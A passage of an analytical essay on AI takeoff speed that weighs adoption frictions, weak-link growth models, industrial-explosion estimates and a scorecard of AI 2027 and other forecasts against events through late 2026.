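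However, layoffs are a poor measure of AI's effect, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say. Firing people is expensive, so a company that needs fewer workers will usually hire less and wait for people to leave. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Federal Reserve study that estimated employment of software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI.

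If AI mainly reduces hiring, young people should feel it first. The studies published in 2026 disagree about whether they have:

- In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.
- In France, the Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but saw no clear fall in the total number of workers.
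- In Canada, according to Head Topics (November 2026), the national statistics agency found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

AI may already be affecting who gets hired, but it hasn't caused the broad fall in demand for workers that one might expect early in an impact takeoff. This is only weak evidence about what happens later, because the AI that firms are adopting now still needs a lot of supervision.

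### Waymo

Self-driving cars are a useful test because they work but have still spread slowly. In 2009 Google began the project that became Waymo. By November 2026 Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week. The company found that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

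On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. City rides continued. Carscoops (2026) reports that by the end of the month the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of them for a problem it couldn't yet fix.

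A good average record therefore wasn't enough. Regulators also care about rare situations, and because every car runs the same software, many are likely to make the same mistake. Scale is another problem. Waymo's total mileage up to June 2026 was less than 0.01% of the roughly three trillion miles Americans drive each year.

But much of the delay since 2009 came from the cars not yet being good enough. Waymo spent many of those years teaching them to drive safely, and driving into a construction closure was also a failure of capability. It's therefore hard to say how long adoption would have taken if a fully reliable AI driver had existed from the start. Driving is also unusually demanding, because mistakes can kill people and every new AI driver needs a car. An AI that prepares tax returns faces neither problem, so Waymo's history is a better guide to surgery and construction than to most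 office work.

### Does slow adoption hold back the AI companies?

Almost all of the frictions that slow a hospital's adoption of AI are weak or absent in AI research. AI companies can use a new model as soon as they have trained it. Their staff already know how to work with AI, and they rarely need a regulator's permission to run an experiment. Mistakes mostly waste time and computing power.

OpenAI already uses AI agents for research on a large scale. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. Some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. The acceleration METR measured at Anthropic also came when most American firms did not use AI.

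Having access to AI doesn't help with work that AI can't do. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Narayanan, Kapoor et al., 2026) gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars and six days. The original researchers rejected both resulting papers. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but abandoned them too quickly, and they responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing course. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they hadn't seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of that method's gains. But these are limits on capability, so better models could remove them without any change in the wider economy.

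Slow adoption affects AI companies mainly by reducing their revenue. Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition for self-sustaining acceleration to cover this. In simplified form, it becomes:

strength of the research loop + strength of the loops through the economy > 1

The first term covers AI improving its own algorithms, and the second covers AI earning money to buy more chips and data. If customers adopt AI slowly, the second term shrinks, and if they don't adopt it at all, only the first is left.

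Suppose the research loop has a strength of 0.6, close to the 0.56 that Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply, and the economic loops add 0.5, for a total of 1.1. Progress then accelerates. If slow adoption halves the economic part, the total falls to 0.85 and the acceleration fades. But if the research loop alone reaches 1.1, progress accelerates even with no customers. Slow adoption therefore matters most for capability takeoff while AI is only moderately useful in research. It would also leave companies like Anthropic unable to pay for the hundreds of billions of dollars of computing they have ordered.

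If AI has to learn some jobs by doing them, slow adoption will also delay progress in those jobs, because AI will get less feedback. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI quickly gets better at improving algorithms and at other tasks with easily checked answers, but not at most economically valuable work. In that case, AI research could take off while a full takeoff across all cognitive tasks took much longer.

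Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence, because they think a better design can't overcome the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. This is the weakest part of their case, since malpractice law and old hospital software don't stop a company from testing a new algorithm. A shortage of chips or data might, but those are separate objections. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve recursive self-improvement.

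### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that more capable AI won't overcome the barriers to adoption. That seems too strong for barriers such as reliability, integration and training. An AI that makes fewer mistakes needs less checking. Connecting it to a company's records is mostly programming, and the AI could explain to people how to use it. OpenAI currently sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use its models. A capable enough AI could do most of that work for every customer at once.

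A more capable AI might also need less integration. If it can use the same software and read the same messages as a human employee, a firm can use it much as it would a remote contractor, without redesigning its systems. New companies could organise themselves around AI from the start, and established firms would then have to adapt more quickly or lose business to them.

The argument is much stronger for law, liability and anything that requires waiting. AI can write an application to a regulator in minutes, but the regulator still has to decide whether to trust it. Governments can shorten some of this delay by changing rules quickly when they think they have to, and a country that expects large benefits from AI, or fears falling behind a rival, has a reason to do so.

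How all this affects the *length* of impact takeoff is less obvious than it looks. If every task takes equally long to go from possible to widespread, impact takeoff starts later but lasts no longer. It becomes longer only if the last tasks have longer delays than the first ones. Suppose AI becomes able to do 20% of tasks in 2028 and all of them in 2031:

| Delay for the first tasks | Delay for the last tasks | When firms use AI for 20% and then 100% of tasks | Length |
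| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 2028 to 2031 | 3 years |
| 4 years | 4 years | 2032 to 2035 | 3 years |
| 2 years | 8 years | 2030 to 2039 | 9 years |
| 4 years | 2 years | 2032 to 2033 | 1 year |

Narayanan and Kapoor's view is closest to the third row, because they expect changes to institutions and laws to take longest. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan estimates "decades, not months or years", which would need even longer delays for the last tasks than that row assumes. The fourth row shows what happens if AI gets good enough to speed up its own adoption. Slow-moving firms delay the early tasks but not the later ones, so several years of progress reach the economy almost at once.

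The case in the third row is more likely for the economy as a whole, since some regulated and safety-critical work will almost certainly lag. But the fourth could easily apply to office work, where better AI would reduce most of the barriers. Some industries will therefore probably take decades to make the transition, but it seems unlikely that all of them will.

The deployment objection is therefore strong against *GATE*'s near-term growth forecasts, since firms would have to start using AI widely within months to produce 23% growth in 2027. It is much weaker against a forecast that AI companies will automate their own research. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sympathises with sceptical arguments in general but thinks they show at most that forecasters are wrong about speed and scale, not about where AI is heading.

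Slow adoption may also give people less warning than they expect. If capable AI is used for several years mostly inside the companies that build it, employment and productivity figures will look fairly normal during that time. Anyone who waits for those figures to change before preparing could face AI several generations more advanced than the systems they see at work.

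## Would the slowest steps in the economy hold back growth and invention?

Even a firm that uses AI for everything AI can do will have some tasks left over. A weak link is a necessary task that stays slow or costly, which limits the output of the whole process. If the economy has enough weak links, AI could do most work almost for free and still leave people only moderately richer.

The best-known version of this argument comes from Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. Computers do long calculations almost instantly, but someone still has to decide what to calculate. Over that period, American income per person kept growing at about 2% a year, as it had for a century before.

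### What would unlimited software be worth?

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turn the argument into a formula. They treat tasks as complements, which means that the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1. Suppose some group of tasks accounts for a share *s* of GDP, and AI becomes infinitely productive at all of them. If the elasticity is 0.5 and nothing else changes, total output rises by a factor of

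1 / (1 − *s*)

The same arithmetic applies to a car journey. If a third of the driving time is on the motorway and that part becomes instantaneous, the trip takes two-thirds as long, so the average speed rises by 50%. No improvement to the motorway can raise it further, because the remaining time is spent on other roads.

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would multiply output by 1/0.98, an increase of about 2%. Workers receive about two-thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for cognitive tasks. Cognitive tasks would then be one-third of GDP, and making them unlimited and free would multiply output by 1/(2/3), an increase of 50%.

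For other elasticities, the ceiling works as it did for experiment compute:

| Elasticity | Gain from unlimited software (*s* = 2%) | Gain from unlimited cognitive work (*s* = one-third) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.67 | 4% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Economists' estimates of how easily firms substitute machines for workers (the elasticity of substitution) mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as an upper limit for tasks, because a firm can also respond to prices by moving a task from a worker to a machine, and they use 0.3. They also note that computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. Computing power grew enormously over that period, but its price fell even faster, as one would expect if computers can't do much without other things that stayed scarce.

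Jones has since published an even lower estimate. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones calculates that replacing all cognitive labour would add 19% to GDP even if that labour were half of all inputs. The formula implies an elasticity of 0.2 in this case.

But none of these numbers is a forecast. The formula keeps the output of every other task fixed, which means that the people whose work AI takes over do nothing else. If they all moved into physical jobs and were as good at them as the people already there, output would double with an elasticity of 0.5, instead of rising by 50%. The formula also leaves out anything that unlimited cognitive work might invent.

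### How slowly does growth accelerate?

Jones and Tonetti's fuller model adds invention. Research produces ideas, which improve machines. Firms then give machines more tasks, output rises, and some of the extra output pays for more research.

They fitted the model to American economic history since 1950. They estimate that machines did about a third of business tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, and got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If firms had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity, the growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain. So past growth came mostly from using machines for more tasks, and better machines for the old tasks would have added little by themselves.

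The model gives very different futures depending on how fast machines improve:

| | Machines improve as in business generally | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 percentage points | 9.5 percentage points |
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Almost 10% a year by 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do everything | No visible difference for 75 years | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |

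Income can't become infinite. At the point where the equations give an infinite income, growth has become too fast for them to describe, so they stop being useful. In the slower case, income in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.

These results come from a preliminary draft and have changed over time. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarised a February presentation of the work as predicting explosive growth only after a 75-year delay. In slides from May, Jones showed growth reaching 13% in the faster case, up from just under 10% in March.

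The historical estimates are also shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines did in each decade, a method they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of machines' yearly lead would fall from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

Their qualitative result is more convincing. Even when every machine in the economy improves as fast as computers have, the remaining human tasks hold back the explosion for decades. This is good evidence that fast-improving machines aren't enough for a fast impact takeoff. AI would also have to take over the remaining tasks much faster than machines have in the past.

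### What happens when machines can do the last task?

AI optimists expect AI to take over the slow tasks too. Bayesian Investor argues in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) that the elasticity of substitution between tasks stops mattering once people no longer do any of the slow ones. Jones and Tonetti describe work that people will probably do for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

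Jones and Tonetti's equations support the general point, since growth explodes in their model once machines can do everything. The disagreement is about when that will happen. Bayesian Investor mainly cites AI's quick improvement on METR's task horizon and other benchmarks, and claims that the pattern will carry over to physical work. The argument depends mostly on that claim, but METR's tasks are done on a computer, so they provide little evidence about how soon a robot could rewire a house.

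Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes the better criticism that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve productivity on all tasks in a fixed pattern, but real companies would direct their research at the bottlenecks because removing one would be very profitable. The model also doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI can't improve itself faster than it improves everything else. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

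Some tasks may stay human permanently, because the law requires it or because customers prefer a person. If people must always do 5% of tasks and the elasticity is 0.3, then under Jones and Tonetti's formula, perfecting the other 95% makes output only 3.6 times as large. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), considers the same 5% case in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) and concludes that production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers.

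The two results differ because Binder assumes people can change jobs. If everyone moves to the remaining tasks, 20 times as many people do them, so output can rise 20-fold even if nothing can substitute for those tasks. With an elasticity of 0.3, the increase could be about 72-fold if workers can move freely. Both figures depend on people being able to do the remaining work. An accountant might retrain as a kindergarten assistant, but it's harder to imagine millions of accountants becoming surgeons. Still, the remaining 5% of tasks look much less restrictive if people can move into them.

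Davidson's model already includes weak links of this kind, both in the tasks AI can't yet do and in the physical equipment that even unlimited AGIs would need. A critic who subtracted their effect from Davidson's forecast would therefore count it twice.

A critic can argue that Davidson's limits are too loose. If the elasticity is Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 rather than Davidson's two-thirds, automating half of research tasks can raise research output at most 2.7-fold instead of eightfold. Automating three-quarters of tasks can raise it at most about sevenfold instead of 64-fold. The lower elasticity would reduce AI's help with research through most of takeoff and so lengthen takeoff. *GATE* uses an elasticity of about 0.6, which is much closer to Davidson's. But economists measured these elasticities on ordinary firms, not on AI laboratories, and the limit disappears once AI can do all research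 tasks.

### Will AI automate research first, or everything else?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that most of AI's value will come from using it in ordinary jobs. Many AI leaders instead expect most of the benefits to come from faster science.

American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Erdil and Barnett estimate that private and public research contributed about 0.4 percentage points of this, or a fifth. About half of the growth came from giving each worker more equipment, and the rest from things like better management, practice and the spread of existing knowledge. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research, so if AI can replace workers, there is far more money to be made by using it outside research.

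Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI could automate research before most other jobs. They judged that only six of a medical scientist's 14 tasks could be done with abstract reasoning alone, and only one of those six was among the five most important. Tasks that required more than that included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. By the time AI can do all 14 tasks, it can probably also do the work of most shop assistants and estate agents. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect several publicly visible waves of job losses before AI transforms growth.

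They still think broad automation could eventually make the economy grow ten times as fast as today or faster. They also accept that an AI used only for research would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

The argument is persuasive about where money is spent, but research spending may have had larger benefits than the statistics show, since other firms copy successful ideas. Erdil and Barnett reply that even if research caused all growth in total factor productivity, 1% more spending on it would raise output by about 0.3%, compared with about 0.6% for 1% more labour.

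Its prediction about the order of automation holds up better for medicine than for AI. AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers and have no tissue samples to prepare. AI agents were already completing many research tasks at OpenAI in 2026, when most American firms didn't use AI at all. So AI companies could plausibly automate most of their own research before AI replaces many shop assistants. Capability takeoff depends on how fast better algorithms would make AI improve, and the value of AI research in today's economy is also a poor guide to that.

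### How fast could AI invent physical things?

Faster algorithms don't by themselves produce better batteries. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who wrote the Bio Anchors report, proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology. The baseline is the average pace of the past 20 years in fields such as materials, robotics, industrial chemistry and spacecraft. Cotra then asks how many years of progress, at the baseline pace, these fields would make in each calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers in 2028.

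Cotra describes three typical answers:

- **Fast takeoff:** AI first improves its own software for some months, during which physical technology hardly changes. It then invents things in months, weeks or even days that would have taken people centuries.
- **Slow takeoff:** AI has to automate physical work as well, including making chips, before the feedback becomes strong. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years.
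- **No takeoff:** Research goes modestly faster, or AI merely stops it from slowing down.

Cotra thinks different estimates of this number explain much of the remaining disagreement about AI risk. A country with a six-month lead in AI could probably dictate terms to its rivals if that lead gave it weapons centuries ahead of theirs, but not if it were worth only one year of weapons research.

The yardstick is more useful than GDP here, but it averages over technologies that may differ greatly in difficulty. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026) argues that forecasters have thought a lot about how good AI will be but very little about how difficult particular inventions are. It disputes another of Cotra's forecasts, that AI would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at near light speed a year or two after it starts inventing technology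 on its own. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AI will far surpass human experts soon after it automates AI research, but doubts that a shortage of excellent workers is the main obstacle to building such spacecraft.

It proposes choosing one technology and defining it precisely, stating what the AI can do and how many copies there are, and then estimating how long development would take. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build the technology in a few years, smarter AIs surely could too, so the estimate doesn't require predicting how a superintelligence thinks.

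Such analysis has some precedent. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples. These examples also involve showing that something is possible. Tsiolkovsky's equation could not be used to predict how long the engineering would take, and a takeoff forecast needs to estimate that delay.

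GDP could also miss some of the inventions that matter most, such as a new biological weapon. Jones makes the related point that weak links slow down the benefits of AI, because almost every link has to improve first, but someone who wants to do damage may need to break only one. An AI that is superhuman at software and little else could help a criminal hack a virus laboratory long before it made people much richer.

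### A solar panel that has to last a year

Epoch AI knows of only one public analysis of the kind it wants, Binder's design for a solar power system in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power*. The design is a good example of what intelligence can and can't speed up.

Today's solar panels last about 25 years, and most of their material is there to make them last. Binder's panel needs to work for only one year. It is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. The film contains two light-absorbing layers of perovskite, a type of crystal, each 0.0005 millimetres thick. Iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into iron, supply power at night.

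Someone has to build a working version of this system before robots can mass-produce it. Laboratory cells of this type have converted 28% of sunlight into electricity, but companies don't yet make them at scale. The batteries depend on a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of the 8,760 hours in a year. AI could test 10,000 catalysts at once, but finding out whether any of them lasts a year would still take a year. If the best candidate fails after 11 months and its replacement needs one more revision, testing takes about three years. Heating the samples or running them harder could shorten each round, but only if researchers have confirmed that rapid wear predicts ordinary wear.

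AI could also avoid the test by using a simpler catalyst. The batteries would then return about 50% of the energy put into them instead of 55%, a small enough loss for the project to go ahead. Good engineers often make substitutions like this, and a very capable AI should be better at it. Doing without the perovskite layers would be harder, because the whole panel is designed around them.

Tooling is the next source of delay. The perovskite needs an aluminium oxide barrier to keep water out. Makers of flexible electronics use a slow process that adds this coating one atomic layer at a time, so Binder bases the costs on faster methods. Engineers would have to build machines that coat huge areas quickly, find out why the first films leak, and modify the machines. Binder chose ordinary silicon for the power converters because crystals of the better material, silicon carbide, grow too slowly,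 which makes the converter core about 2.7 times as heavy.

Construction comes next. The system needs 36 industrial processes, from smelting aluminium to making power electronics, and each needs its own plant. Binder asks how fast the whole system could multiply if it had to supply the energy for its own expansion.

With batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system produces as much energy as went into making it in 10.4 days. If nothing else used energy, it could therefore double about every seven days. But the factories take energy to build as well. When the system grows quickly, most factories are young and have made few panels, so each panel has to account for a larger part of a factory's energy cost. The maximum daily growth rate, λ, solves

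10.4λ + 154λ² = 1

The first term is the energy that goes directly into the panels, lines and batteries, and the second is the energy for the factories. The solution is about 0.054, or 5.4% a day.

| What the calculation includes | Shortest doubling time |
| --- | --- |
| Energy for the panels, lines and batteries | 7 days |
| Energy for the factories as well | 13 days |
| Time to process materials and build the factories | 16 days |

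Even if every step in the supply chain had to wait 12 days for its materials, the doubling time would stay between about ten days and a month in all the designs Binder considered.

This result assumes abundant robot labour, factories with almost no delay between steps, and technology that may take decades to engineer at the human pace. Binder used Claude to help design the system and estimate the size of the plants, most of which are lighter than their present-day equivalents. The design would also exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, a few doublings above the world's present power use, though seawater could supply more iodine and another design might not need caesium.

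The time before the first working factory could easily matter more than the doubling time. Growing from one megawatt to one terawatt takes 20 doublings, or 320 days at 16 days each. In the example above, testing alone took about three years. Running AI 100 times as fast would shorten the design work between tests but not the tests themselves.

The result is also only an upper limit on growth because it covers energy alone, so the economy may not be able to double in weeks even if solar power can. In Binder's model of an economy with today's technology and no human workers, output can double in about seven months. Making energy free shortens this only to about five and a half months, because machine tools and steel then become the bottleneck. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up with the new solar power system, but is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, which have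 much longer supply chains.

### Robots that build robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) considers the whole physical economy and describes three stages. AI first tells human workers how to work better, then robots replace those workers, and finally very small machines build things almost atom by atom.

The first stage needs no new machines. Forethought guesses that AI's instructions could make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that office workers moving into manual jobs could double the workforce, together raising physical output about tenfold. This looks optimistic, because the best firms are so productive partly due to better equipment, which advice can't provide, and twice as many workers can't produce twice as much on the same number of machines.

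For the second stage, Forethought estimates that the number of robots could double in about a year, assuming that AI can control them as well as people control their bodies. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. One calculation starts from American manufacturing, which each year produces output worth about half as much as its buildings and machines. If all of that output went into more factories, capital would double in about two years, and running the factories day and night under better management could cut this to a year or less.

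Another estimate starts from a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year, by working around the clock and faster than an average person. The robot would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories in a hurry is expensive, which lengthens the estimate to between one and two years. Replacing paid engineers with cheap AI shortens it to about one year.

Growth would speed up as robots got cheaper. Forethought expects one to five doublings in the number of robots before the growth rate itself doubles. Take three as an example. The first three doublings last a year each, the next three half a year each, then a quarter, and the total time is

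3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years

The total is two years with one doubling per step and ten years with five. Resources or physics would stop this series well before its end, but the total depends heavily on the learning rate, which nobody has measured well for robots. To estimate a top speed, Forethought cites fruit fly populations, which can double in days, and rat populations, which can double in about six weeks. Epoch AI calls such comparisons weak evidence, which seems right because robots, unlike animals, need chip factories to multiply.

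Binder's August article reaches a similar doubling time from much better data. The US government's input-output tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables list the equipment each one owns. From the 2017 tables, Binder calculated the fastest rate at which all these industries could expand together if robots did the work and all output went into growth. At that rate, output would double in about a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants replaced fossil fuels at today's production costs, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one. If half of output went to consumers, it would be 20 months.

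None of this requires new technology. Extra factories are of little use today without more people to work in them, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If factories could also make their own workers, owners would have a reason to reinvest far more.

This is also the strongest answer to Jones and Tonetti. Their weak links are tasks that GDP depends on, including kindergartens and care for the elderly. Childcare isn't an input to building machines, so steel, power and robot production could double every year while people went on paying other people to look after their children. GDP might then grow much more slowly than industrial capacity, which is the better guide to military power.

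Binder's calculation still assumes AI that can do all human work, at a competitive cost and through robots. Binder argues that industrial arms have been precise and strong enough for decades and lacked only a good controller. That's plausible for welding and machining, but less so for construction sites, where conditions change daily. According to a comment accompanying Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is.

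Growth would also start slowly compared with the headline doubling times. If AGI arrived today, it would have almost no robots to control, and the machine tools needed to make them would be scarce. In Binder's simulation of the transition, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and then again in another two. If world output followed the same path as electricity, the takeoff would count as slow by Christiano's definition, because a four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling.

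## How well have the forecasts and their critics matched events?

Nobody can yet score a forecast of full automation or 20% economic growth. But forecasters and critics also made predictions about 2025 and 2026, and some were specific enough to check.

### AI 2027 so far

The most specific predictions came from the *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by one of the scenario's contributors, describes AI agents that improve gradually in 2025 and 2026 and substantially speed up AI research in 2027. In the scenario, AI passes human level around mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

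At first, progress was slower than the scenario predicted. Readers compared the two in August 2025 in an online thread, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The best AI had scored about 64% on SWE-bench when the scenario came out. The scenario predicted 85% by the end of August, but the top score was only 75%, about half of the predicted gain. OpenAI's new GPT-5 had a task horizon of 25 minutes at an 80% success rate, while the scenario's superexponential curve reached four hours by the end of the year. One commenter called this strong evidence against the curve and couldn't see any model reaching eight times GPT-5's horizon in 2025.

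The commenter was right about 2025. But METR then measured a horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, so the milestone came only about four months late. Going from 25 minutes to four hours takes 3.3 doublings. Over eight months, that is one doubling every two and a half months, faster than the 4.5 months that the forecasters had started from. (Mythos was unusually good for its time, so this overstates the underlying trend.)

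Progress was falling behind the scenario but was still faster than its long-run trend. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that the horizon was doubling every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically.

In the August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in their own scenario. They had predicted that companies would automate much of their coding in early 2026, and they consider this prediction very accurate. They had also predicted that Chinese models would be about six months behind, but the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index was about four months.

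The political predictions did worse. The scenario predicted that by mid-2026 China's government would be merging the country's AI projects and investing heavily in computing, but there is no sign of either. It also predicted that the leading American company would be secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled staff, but the forecasters doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI are secure even against current AI agents. Their largest numerical error was in predicting public attention to AI.

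The forecasters assigned these grades themselves, and in August they left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. That probably makes the scenario look slightly more accurate than it was, since its SWE-bench prediction was one of its clearer misses.

### Later, then earlier again

The forecasters' dates have moved a lot since the scenario came out:

| Date of forecast | What they expected |
| --- | --- |
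| April 2025 | The scenario has AI passing the human level in mid-2027 and superintelligence by early 2028 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo expects fully automated coding in late 2029, and the project's new model gives superintelligence in 2034 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo expects fully automated coding in mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
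| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

They define a superhuman AI researcher as an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI.

When the new model came out, Kokotajlo wrote that things were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. He added that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published the scenario. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, for example, had been 2030, so the first change was smaller than it looks.

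The change in November was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with AI causing about 80% of the acceleration. They take this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times, which follows if the 80% applies on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

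The forecasters now put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. They also calculate that AI's effect on research speed is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, it was one of the measures furthest behind. Some of that change is real progress, but the forecasters also switched from their own estimates of the speed-up to METR's, so the two comparisons don't show that actual progress overtook the scenario in three months.

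### Davidson and the people who expected slower progress

In 2023, Davidson's median date for AGI was 2043, so it's too early to say whether he was right, but several of his inputs were too cautious. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that software efficiency now improves about four times as fast as he assumed. His forecasts for spending and chip prices after "wake-up" imply that the world's purchases of computing power grow about 1.6-fold a year, but the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025.

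In Davidson's median simulation, software improves as fast as it does today only in the last two years before full automation. But even before AI helped much, software was improving faster than Davidson assumed, so the mismatch arises mostly because the model's baseline was too slow. It doesn't mean that full automation is less than two years away.

Ege Erdil argued in 2025 that AI would take decades to automate most work, and it is too early to judge that forecast. Erdil and Barnett doubted that AI would automate research before most other jobs. So far, that doubt has held up worse for AI research than for laboratory science.

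Forecasts of a slowdown in scaling have done badly so far. The slowdown in compute that Epoch AI expected hadn't arrived by late 2026, and OpenAI's progress in pretraining that year was evidence against the view that the easy gains there had run out. Twyman's *Daily AI Report from D.C.* recounts that in October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI's output as slop and thought AGI was a decade away. By December, after trying new coding agents, he said programming had changed dramatically. He had changed his mind about what agents could do, but AGI could still be a decade away.

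Ryan Greenblatt has been wrong in both directions. In 2025 he thought a 50% task horizon of eight hours by August was a serious possibility, but GPT-5's was two hours and 17 minutes. He then underestimated progress in 2026. In *My picture of the present in AI* (April 2026), he estimated that AI made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic 1.6 times as fast but had sped up overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times. The overall speedup is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and algorithms account for perhaps 60–80% of progress. His highest estimate for the year was about 1.3 times.

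Greenblatt's April figure may well have been right at the time. Lifland and colleagues consider a speed-up of 1.2 times in May plausible. If the speed-up then reached 1.7 times by November, the extra speed grew from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every three months. Greenblatt would then have misjudged how fast AI's contribution was growing, which is the most important quantity in an argument about takeoff.

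| Prediction | What happened by December 2026 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench by August 2025 | 75% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*: four-hour horizon by the end of 2025 | Four hours in about April 2026 | Slightly too fast |
| *AI 2027*: much of coding automated in early 2026 | This happened | About right |
| *AI 2027*: China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of it | Wrong |
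| Davidson, 2023: software efficiency doubles every 2.5 years | Doubles in a year or less | Too slow |
| Epoch AI, 2025: longer lead times slow the growth of compute | No slowdown yet | Too slow so far |
| Greenblatt, 2026: AI speeds up progress by at most 1.3 times | About 1.7 times at Anthropic, on METR's figures | Probably too slow |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026: under 4% chance of 1.7 times by November | The same | Probably too slow |
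| Erdil, 2025: decades to full automation | Not yet known | Open |

The forecasts of fast progress were mostly wrong in 2025, and the forecasts of slower progress were mostly wrong in 2026. But the last two misses depend on METR's estimate for a single company, and critics dispute that estimate.

### Do benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do?

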